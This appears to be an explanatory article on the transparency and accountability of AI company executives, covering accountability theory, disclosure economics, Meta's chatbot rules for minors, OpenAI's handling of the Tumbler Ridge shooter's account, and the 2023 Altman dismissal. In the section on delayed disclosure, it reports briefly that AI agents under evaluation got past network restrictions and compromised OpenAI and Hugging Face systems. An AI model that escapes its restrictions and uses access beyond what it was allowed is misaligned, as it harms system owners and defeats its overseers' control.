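# Transparency and accountability of AI company leaders

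## What does it mean for an AI company's leaders to be transparent?

Leadership transparency is the degree to which a company's executives disclose, fully and truthfully, what they know, what they decide and what they stand to gain. In artificial intelligence, it matters most at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own models, decide when a model is fit to sell, and hold most of the evidence about how it behaves afterwards, so governments and customers depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

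Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude; his sister Daniela Amodei is its chair and president, according to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* At Google, Sundar Pichai is chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He took over in August 2026, when co-founder Demis Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, with Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Elon Musk leads xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

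Even AI company leaders know little about one another's work. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman about Anthropic's safety practices at a conference in November 2026, he replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

### Accountability and its parts

Disclosure matters mostly because of what other people can do with it. The most widely used account of this is in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.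 Bovens was writing about officials of the European Union, but later authors have applied his definition to AI. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards the forum judges by, and holds that the relation exists only when every element is present.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent for tidying office files. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. In tests before release, the agent wrongly deleted files in three of a hundred runs, and the chief executive approved the sale anyway. The board of directors calls the chief executive in to explain, questions the explanation, and decides whether the approval was reasonable. It can then cut the chief executive's pay or dismiss them.

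Removing any of these parts weakens accountability. Without a duty to appear, the chief executive can decline the invitation. If the directors get only a written statement and cannot question it, they may read about the ninety-seven good runs and never learn that they should ask about the other three. If they can ask questions but never reach a judgement, the meeting is only a conversation. If they judge the release reckless but cannot impose consequences, the chief executive can do the same next year. If there is no board and the company only posts the explanation on its website, the explanation is addressed to no one in particular and nobody has the standing to reject it.

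Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, but he requires only that a sanction be possible. He also counts informal consequences, such as the ordeal of answering in front of television cameras or the loss of reputation, and he allows that one body may expose a failure while another acts on it. This broad definition matters for AI companies because several of the forums that question their executives have no formal power to punish them.

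On this account, accountability requires transparency, but transparency alone is not enough. For example, OpenAI published an essay on human control of AI around ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company disclosed in the essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. The disclosure is useful, but OpenAI chose the subject, timing and amount of detail, and publishing the essay did not oblige anyone at the company to take questions about it.

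Hundreds of people may have a hand in a model's release, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out who contributed what and who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the company as a single actor, hold the chief executive responsible for everything below, blame every member equally, or judge each person by what they did. Bovens considers the last approach the most morally adequate, because it lets nobody hide behind the organisation and does not put all the blame on those in charge. It is also demanding, because it needs records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes naming a person responsible for every consequential decision about a frontier system and recording who challenged it beforehand. In line with Bovens's definition, the paper also warns that a record that cannot change anything provides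 answerability without accountability.

### Candid leaders and explainable models

Much of the writing on AI uses "transparency" in a different sense, to mean that people can understand how a model arrives at its output. Researchers call this explainability or interpretability. The two meanings are easily confused. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, puts both under one heading, "lack of transparency or interpretability". It lists a complaint from Citigroup that most developers do not disclose their training data and a warning from Mastercard that nobody can retrace the logic of an inscrutable model. Developers know what data they used and could disclose it, but even an honest executive cannot explain a model's output if researchers do not yet know how to.

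A chief executive can be entirely candid about a model that nobody understands, by admitting this and publishing its failures, while another could hide complaints about a simple program that is fully understood.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 400 people, shows that explanation is only a small part of transparency. The survey covered thirteen features. Six could appear on a user's screen, such as plain-language explanations, source citations and confidence indicators. The other seven concerned governance, including independent audits, information on training data and ways to seek redress. Leadership transparency is closest to the governance features, but none of the thirteen covers what executives knew when they approved a product or what they earn from it.

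In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) asks whether an AI system can itself be the actor in Bovens's relation. Kun concludes that in too many cases we cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. If Kun is right, the people who built and released the system are left to answer for it.

### What developers publish

Most of what outsiders learn about a model comes from a few kinds of document. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The three bad runs of the file-tidying agent would be reported there. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually deals with severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An incident report notifies an authority or the public that a system has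 caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for an incident reporting system on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious failure. Some legislatures have begun to require parts of these documents.

Companies write their own system cards and frameworks, and the quality varies. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking. A card also describes a model at one moment, while the product keeps changing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, finds that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but give limited detail on method, involve few outsiders, and make the results hard to reproduce. They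 are most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effect.

### Six forms of opacity

Leaders can keep a forum uninformed in at least six ways. The examples in the table all use the imaginary file-tidying agent.

| Form | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The company publishes nothing about the deletions. | A duty to publish test failures |
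| Delay | The chief executive learns of the deletions in March and tells customers in September. | A deadline that runs from the day of discovery |
| Selective disclosure | The company advertises the agent's speed and leaves out the deletions. | A list of required contents that the company does not write |
| Evasion | Asked whether the agent has ever deleted files, the chief executive talks about the company's commitment to safety. | A follow-up question from someone who can insist |
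| False statement | The chief executive replies that the agent has never deleted a file. | A correction, and a penalty if the speaker knew better |
| Restricting what others may say | The company makes departing engineers promise never to discuss the tests. | Legal protection for people who speak |

Silence is the hardest to judge, because companies keep many things private for ordinary reasons. Smith and colleagues mention competition, intellectual property, the fear of lawsuits, and the claim that secrecy protects security or privacy. Blame depends on whether the leaders had a duty to speak and whether anyone was relying on them to.

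Judging a delay in disclosure requires knowing when the company understood what had happened. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Executives cannot disclose what nobody in the company has understood. A delay before that point suggests that the company needs better monitoring, while a delay afterwards suggests that someone decided to wait.

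Selective disclosure seems worse than silence in most cases. Customers who hear nothing know they lack information, whereas those who hear only true, favourable facts believe they are fully informed. The practice is common and often harmless. When Kavukcuoglu discussed Google's Neon model in November 2026, he did not disclose user numbers or market share, although, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Neon had reportedly drawn more daily users on two Google products than any other model. Nobody's safety depended on those figures, but disclosing test results selectively would be a serious matter.

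An executive evades a question by giving a reply that doesn't answer it. Refusal is different, because an executive who says "I will not discuss that" lets the questioner know that something is being withheld, and may have a good legal reason. Altman's "I don't know" about Anthropic was, taken at face value, a direct answer. An evasive reply contains nothing false, so it can't be punished as a lie. The questioner's best response is to ask again, more narrowly, for a number or a name.

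False statements are often the hardest case to prove, though they look like the simplest, because the speaker may have lied, been careless, or repeated a subordinate's mistake in good faith. A forum can't tell which from the words alone, so it needs documents and testimony about what the speaker knew at the time.

Restrictions on what other people may say can conceal all the other failings. Some are legitimate, such as those that stop an engineer from taking a design to a competitor. But when a contract or a threat stops staff from reporting danger, a board or regulator loses its means of checking what executives tell it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend clear protection for whistleblowers, meaning insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. They also recommend safe harbours, which protect outside testers from legal retaliation.

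### The forums and what they need to know

Bovens observed that public bodies face many forums at once, each of which wants different information and judges by different criteria. AI companies do too, so a disclosure that satisfies one forum may be useless to another.

Before a release, the board needs to know about failed tests, staff objections, and any personal gain the chief executive expects from going ahead. It cannot oversee the company without this information, which it normally gets from the very executives it supervises. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain of such dependence, from society through governments and boards down to users, in which the better-informed party at each link may also have the stronger incentive to proceed. In September 2026, the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*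 (2026) reports that its commitments include board oversight.

Investors want to know whether a product could bring lawsuits, a recall or a ban, and how the founders' interests compare with their own. Companies must disclose some of this when they list on a stock market. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has ruled out a listing in 2026. Anthropic's financial filing listed the holdings of its seven co-founders, each of whom expected to keep a stake worth more than $17 billion, WOKV reports. The value of a founder's stake does not by itself show how much voting control the founder has.

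Employees need to know whether their warnings reached the company's leaders, what the leaders decided, and whether public statements match the results employees saw themselves. Employees are unusual among the groups that leaders answer to, because they often have the evidence but little formal authority to judge anyone with it.

Regulators need detail that most customers would not understand, including methods, raw results and incident logs. They also need to know about models that the public never sees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they use internally. To address concerns about secrecy, it suggests keeping public disclosures general, redacting reports where necessary and letting auditors see the rest under secure conditions.

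Legislators need to know how often agents like the file-tidying one fail across all companies, and whether existing law deals with those failures, more than they need the details of any one case. They must also answer to voters. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* cites a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which some 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

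A court looks at one case and asks who knew what, and when. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because judges work from detailed standards that existed before the dispute. Courts can also obtain evidence that no company would volunteer. During discovery, a stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

Users need to know whether they can rely on the product for their task, what it does with their data and where to complain. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, against 53% of the people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and had only 56 policymakers, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between users and builders is wide. It is debatable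 whether users form a forum at all. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people harmed by someone's blameworthy action are almost always entitled to demand an explanation. Bovens was more doubtful about clients and the general public, who often have no clear body to speak for them and no means of imposing a sanction. The owner of the deleted files can cancel a subscription, but will usually need a regulator or a court to get more than that.

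## Why does executives' silence matter for AI products?

A regulator or a court can help the owner of the deleted files only if it learns what the company knew. For that to happen, a tester or an automated monitor has to detect the problem, someone has to judge it serious enough to report to executives, and the executives have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. If any of these people keeps quiet, outsiders usually do not know that there is anything to ask about.

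When executives stay silent about a product's defects, other people make decisions without knowing about them. Customers compare products by price and what the companies advertise. Parents let a child use a chatbot because they have heard nothing against it. A regulator that works from complaints will not investigate a defect that users mistake for their own error. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but only after somebody has sued, and an injured person who does not suspect the product has no reason to sue.

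Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies drowned out independent research linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and how energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. They say they are not attributing the same motives to AI developers. The comparison holds in a narrower sense, in that the party with the best evidence of harm was also earning money from the product. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made the same complaint about AI companies' safety systems to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

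### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

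Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were errors and contradicted company policy, which prohibits content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced this policy inconsistently. Even on his account, people building the chatbots had guidance that conflicted with the company's policy, and several departments had approved it.

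The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but outsiders could not tell whether the chatbots were malfunctioning or doing what Meta allowed. They could only find out from Meta's rules. The difference matters to parents and regulators because a company can be expected to fix a malfunction without being asked.

In January 2026, a New Mexico court released internal Meta messages that the state's attorney general had obtained through discovery. They indicated that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a longer version of the story, quotes the messages. In January 2024, Meta's head of child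 safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic characters under the age of 18, saying he did not think it "advisable or defensible". In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but the AI product's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

These messages are good evidence that staff gave warnings, but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because he wrote none of them. According to one of them, he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating under-age romantic characters. Stone relied on that message and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. Whoever is right about Zuckerberg, the public first saw the rules 19 months after Sinha's objection, and learned of the objection itself only later, from a lawsuit.

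At the New Mexico trial, Meta argued that it had hidden nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer told the jury the company had repeatedly warned families that harmful content gets past its safeguards. The jury found Meta liable under the state's consumer protection law, with a penalty of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The case concerned Facebook and Instagram generally, so the verdict is little evidence about the chatbot rules. But the defence does show that a general warning can leave out useful information, since a parent who reads that safeguards sometimes fail still does not know that staff asked for an off switch and did not get it.

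### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, said that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it. She said OpenAI did not tell the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

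Survivors and victims' families, who are suing OpenAI and Altman, dispute this account. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false. He said that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs blame, had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to him. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

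On either version, whether the police could assess the threat depended on a threshold that OpenAI alone had set and applied. The company had reasonable grounds for keeping it high. Reporting users too readily can cause distress, for instance when police turn up at someone's home, as the Canadian site SeekYourSounds reported. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small rate of false alarms would send officers to many innocent people. Outsiders still find it hard to judge whether OpenAI struck the right balance in June 2025, and before the attack they could not have judged it at all.

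O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with advice from experts it had engaged "several months" before her letter. She added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found the account today. Altman later promised the minister that the company would apply its new standards to cases flagged in the past, according to the radio station CKOM. The promise suggests that OpenAI had not reviewed its old cases when it first changed the criteria. A review before February might have turned up this account again.

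OpenAI's conduct just after the attack is harder to interpret. The radio station CJME reported a timeline from British Columbia's premier, David Eby. OpenAI met provincial officials on 10 February, shortly before police announced an active shooter, and again on 11 February, a couple of hours after police named Van Rootselaar. Its representatives mentioned no concerns at either meeting. On 12 February the company asked the province how to contact the RCMP. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that the second meeting had been arranged weeks earlier to discuss a possible Canadian office, so OpenAI's representatives there may not have known about the account. OpenAI says it approached the police of its own accord. The public found out on 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal reported the ban and OpenAI confirmed it.

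How much each forum learned after that depended largely on its legal powers. An RCMP spokesman said that every company that had received a request from investigators had complied, according to Narcity's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*. But B.C.'s attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history, as reported by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. In February, the province's privacy commissioner asked for OpenAI's policies and records of the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the commissioner's office, the company did not comply, the office opened an investigation in June and issued a binding order in September,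 and OpenAI went to court to challenge it. The company is entitled to challenge the order, but eight months after the first request, the regulator was still in dispute with it over the documents.

Journalists cannot compel companies to answer questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI can no longer keep a school shooter's disturbing ChatGPT logs secret* (2026) says that OpenAI turned down interviews and repeatedly declined to answer detailed questions about its safety systems. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which may have made OpenAI warier of the magazine than of other outlets.

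### Why outsiders do not assume the worst

Customers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about any company that stays silent. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions customers would do this, and companies would then disclose almost everything without a law requiring it. Economists call this result unravelling.

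Suppose every company tests its product and gets a safety score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely. A company may publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false one. Buyers pay more for a higher score, and they pay a silent company according to the average score of all silent companies.

| Scores already published | Average of the silent companies |
|---|---|
| None | (0 + 25 + 50 + 75 + 100) ÷ 5 = 50 |
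| 100 | (0 + 25 + 50 + 75) ÷ 4 = 37.5 |
| 100, 75 | (0 + 25 + 50) ÷ 3 = 25 |
| 100, 75, 50 | (0 + 25) ÷ 2 = 12.5 |
| 100, 75, 50, 25 | 0 |

If nobody publishes, buyers value every product at 50, so a company with 100 gains by publishing. The average among the silent companies then falls to 37.5, so a company with 75 gains by publishing too. The same reasoning then applies to the company with 50, and then to the one with 25. Only companies with 0 stay silent, so buyers know that any silent company has 0.

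If AI markets worked like this, parents would have guessed the worst about Meta's chatbot rules as soon as they noticed Meta had not published them. The argument assumes, among other things, that buyers know the company has a score to publish. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, some companies have no information and cannot prove that they have none.

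Take ten companies and suppose that five never ran the test. Their products are no better or worse than anyone else's, so on average they would score 50. The other five ran it and got one of each score. Now suppose that the companies with 0 and 25 keep quiet while the other three publish. Buyers face seven silent companies and cannot tell them apart, so they value each at the average:

(5 × 50 + 0 + 25) ÷ 7 = 275 ÷ 7 ≈ 39

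A company that scored 25 would lose by publishing, since silence earns it 39, and a company that scored 0 would lose even more. A company that scored 50 still gains by publishing. No company has a reason to change course, so the unravelling stops there. No other cutoff between hiding and publishing would be stable. If only the company with 0 hid, silence would be worth 250 ÷ 6, or about 42, so the company with 25 would hide too. If the companies with 0, 25 and 50 all hid, silence would be worth 325 ÷ 8, or about 41, so the company with 50 would do better to publish.

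Buyers of the worst product therefore pay as though it scored 39. Companies that never tested are also underpaid, because their products are worth 50 on average but buyers suspect them of hiding a bad result.

Voluntary disclosure also rewards companies for not testing their products. An executive who suspects that a product would score 0 or 25 gains nothing by testing it, because silence is worth 39 either way. The test costs money, and it leaves a document that a court may later obtain. For an executive with no such suspicion, testing is worth about 61 on average, or (39 + 39 + 50 + 75 + 100) ÷ 5, if the test is cheap and the company can withhold a bad score. So the incentive not to test is strongest for products that executives already expect to score badly, which are the ones that most need testing. According to court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit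 Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta rebuffed proposals from its own staff to study how social media affects teenagers' health. That example is not about AI, and a company can have other reasons for turning down a study, but the incentive would be the same.

Dye's model fits the Tumbler Ridge case fairly well. Outsiders did not know whether OpenAI held troubling information about any particular user. OpenAI knew about the first account and says it did not know about the second, but outsiders could not tell the two apart. The case also shows a limit of both models, in which buyers discipline companies by paying less. The people killed at the school did not have to be ChatGPT customers to be harmed. Subscribers may care very little how the company handles threats against strangers, so market pressure is least likely to bring out facts of that kind.

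A fairly modest rule, requiring companies to state whether they had run a particular test, would help with the problem Dye identified. Buyers could then separate the five companies that never tested from the two that were hiding their results. Silence from a company known to have tested would again suggest a 0, and the unravelling could resume. To stop companies from choosing not to test, lawmakers would have to require the test.

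### What secrecy can legitimately cover

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private, but they often withhold a whole document for a reason that applies to only one paragraph. Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, dealt with this problem on 3 December 2026, when OpenAI and Altman asked her to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed.

They gave three reasons: the Canadian police investigation, an American law against disclosing users' stored communications, and privacy law in British Columbia. Corley accepted none of them. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. OpenAI had also failed to show that the communications law applied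 to ChatGPT. She did grant the plaintiffs' request to remove practical guidance on making explosives and other weapons. The parties must file largely unredacted versions of the complaints by 8 December and then propose redactions to the full logs, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

The province said that a blanket seal would hide more than 4,000 pages. OpenAI's lawyers drew on the same message history when they asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. They said that the attacker's use had fallen to about three messages a day from November 2025 and that no message mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Both statements may well be true, but as long as the logs stayed sealed, the public had only the facts that favoured the company and could not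 check their context.

Corley asked what each reason for secrecy actually protects, and the same question works for the other common arguments. Security is a good reason to hide an unrepaired weakness, because attackers could use it. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, it made sense to conceal the route OpenAI's agents had taken until engineers closed it, but security was not a reason to conceal the break-in itself. A company can also fairly hide the exact triggers of its monitoring system, so that dangerous users cannot work around them. It could still publish how many accounts it refers to the police and who makes the decision. Hiding the triggers protects less than it seems to if the attacker got advice from ChatGPT on how to avoid being flagged again, as Mother Jones reported.

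The case for secrecy is probably clearest for dangerous technical detail, since the public can judge a company's conduct without seeing instructions for making a weapon. But people need to know when a model can provide such instructions, and companies can tell them without revealing the instructions themselves. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, quote an April 2025 system card in which OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

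Trade secrets cover training methods, code and unreleased designs, all of which a competitor could copy. It is much less clear that they cover rules of conduct. The programmer Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep its chatbot standards confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best available descriptions of how a system will behave. Publishing all 200 pages might have helped rivals a little, as well as users trying to get around the limits, but a rival would have gained almost nothing from the passages on children.

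Privacy is a good reason to withhold the names of junior staff, who may face harassment, and the conversations of ordinary users. Removing names is often enough. In the New Mexico filing, for example, the public can read one employee's account of Zuckerberg's views without learning who wrote it. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold a chief executive's decision about a product, because the company sells that product to the public. It is also a weak reason to withhold records from a privacy commissioner, though OpenAI may have other legal grounds for resisting the order in British Columbia.

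The need for frank internal debate is the argument that I would expect executives to press hardest, and it deserves to be taken seriously.

If staff expect to read their warnings in a newspaper, some will stop writing them down, and a company that can't debate its decisions in writing will make worse ones. This is a reason for keeping confidential any drafts, tentative opinions and names of people who objected, but not test results, the final decision or the reasons for it. It is a weak reason for withholding information from the company's own board.

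Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a workable compromise for the decision records they propose. An outside supervisor would read each record in full, while the public would get a summary. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it left out of the summary, and could never conceal that the record exists. That last condition directly addresses Dye's problem, since outsiders would at least know there was something to ask for.

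### Whether disclosure changes anything

Sceptics object that publishing more will achieve little if nobody checks what companies publish or acts on it. This is a strong objection. In April 2026, OpenAI had a public statement that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, but readers could not have worked out from it how the company would treat a particular account. The unravelling result doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes that companies cannot publish false scores. If they can, a company that scored 0 can announce 100, and buyers have no reason to believe any company's score.

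Disclosure therefore works only if it is verified. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of the energy industry, where they think stronger independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage. They recommend that governments use companies' expertise but have outsiders test the companies' claims. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company claiming its system is safe should also state what would show it to be unsafe. Without that information, outsiders can't test the claim.

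Exposure can be useful even without formal penalties. Meta withdrew its passages on children within weeks of a journalist's questions. After the Tumbler Ridge ban became public, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Altman apologised to the town in April, and Eby called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026). No regulator had fined either company over these matters when they took these steps.

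In both cases, however, the company also chose the remedy and controlled the evidence that it had worked. Meta declined to give Reuters the corrected version of its chatbot rules.

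## What is known about the candour of OpenAI's chief executive?

A company's directors should be able to check almost anything about it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because, they said, he had made such checks harder. Their announcement that day said a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023).

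OpenAI was then a business controlled by a nonprofit. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or outdo people at most tasks) would benefit everyone. Four directors made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned as OpenAI's president.

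The directors gave no example of anything Altman had hidden or misstated. *OpenAI #10*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an essay in which Altman later recalled that nobody around him could get "satisfactory answers about what had happened, or why". He called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included.

### The staff letter and the return

The dismissal lasted less than a week. Much of the staff threatened to leave, and the vast majority signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement, according to the broadcaster CNA. The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on the board with Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers,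 as Altman and Taylor told employees. In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that had judged an executive and imposed a consequence, and most of its members lost their seats within days of doing so.

OpenAI's lawyers reminded jurors of the letter when the company went on trial in 2026. The letter is fairly weak evidence of Altman's honesty, because several people who backed his return have given other reasons. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, wanted him to stay and pressed the directors to justify themselves more fully. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). A former employee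 named Campbell told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to the website SarkariForms.

Others defended Altman's conduct. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote a week after the dismissal that he at first took seriously the possibility that the board knew of a real problem, but had since decided that the dispute was about long-standing philosophical, personal and political differences. Achiam (2023) would not endorse everything Altman said, but called the record he had seen up close "pretty damn good".

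### The charges and who made them

Toner gave the first detailed account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

Two years later, witnesses gave further evidence under oath at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty a central theme. Jurors in Oakland, California, heard testimony from Sutskever in court, from Murati and Toner on video, and from McCauley.

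The table below grades the main charges. "Documented" means that a public record confirms the charge, "sworn" that a witness stated it under oath, and "reported" that it comes from an interview or a press account. "Disputed" means that Altman, OpenAI or another witness replied to that specific charge. Altman also told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. This general denial applies to every sworn charge of dishonesty.

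| Charge | Where it comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT | Toner, McCauley and another former director, Shivon Zilis | Sworn; importance disputed |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | Reported |
| He wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati | Sworn |
| He lied to directors in an attempt to remove Toner | Toner and McCauley | Sworn |
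| He set executives against one another | Murati and Sutskever | Sworn |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner | Ownership documented; silence reported |
| He told senators he had no equity in OpenAI, despite an indirect interest | Senate hearing and OpenAI's website | Documented |
| He concealed stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI | Musk's lawyers and McCauley | Stakes documented; concealment disputed |

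The best-supported charge is that Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". McCauley testified that Altman had failed to inform the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of the release. Jurors have reason to treat her testimony with caution, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had made the same charge two years earlier.

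Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. This is a reasonable argument that the launch did not look important at the time, since few people foresaw how popular the product would become, but it does not contradict Toner's account of how the directors found out.

Toner said in the podcast interview that Altman had several times misinformed the board about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. Murati testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her account alone does not establish that Altman knew the statement was false, but either way the model could have gone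 without the board's review.

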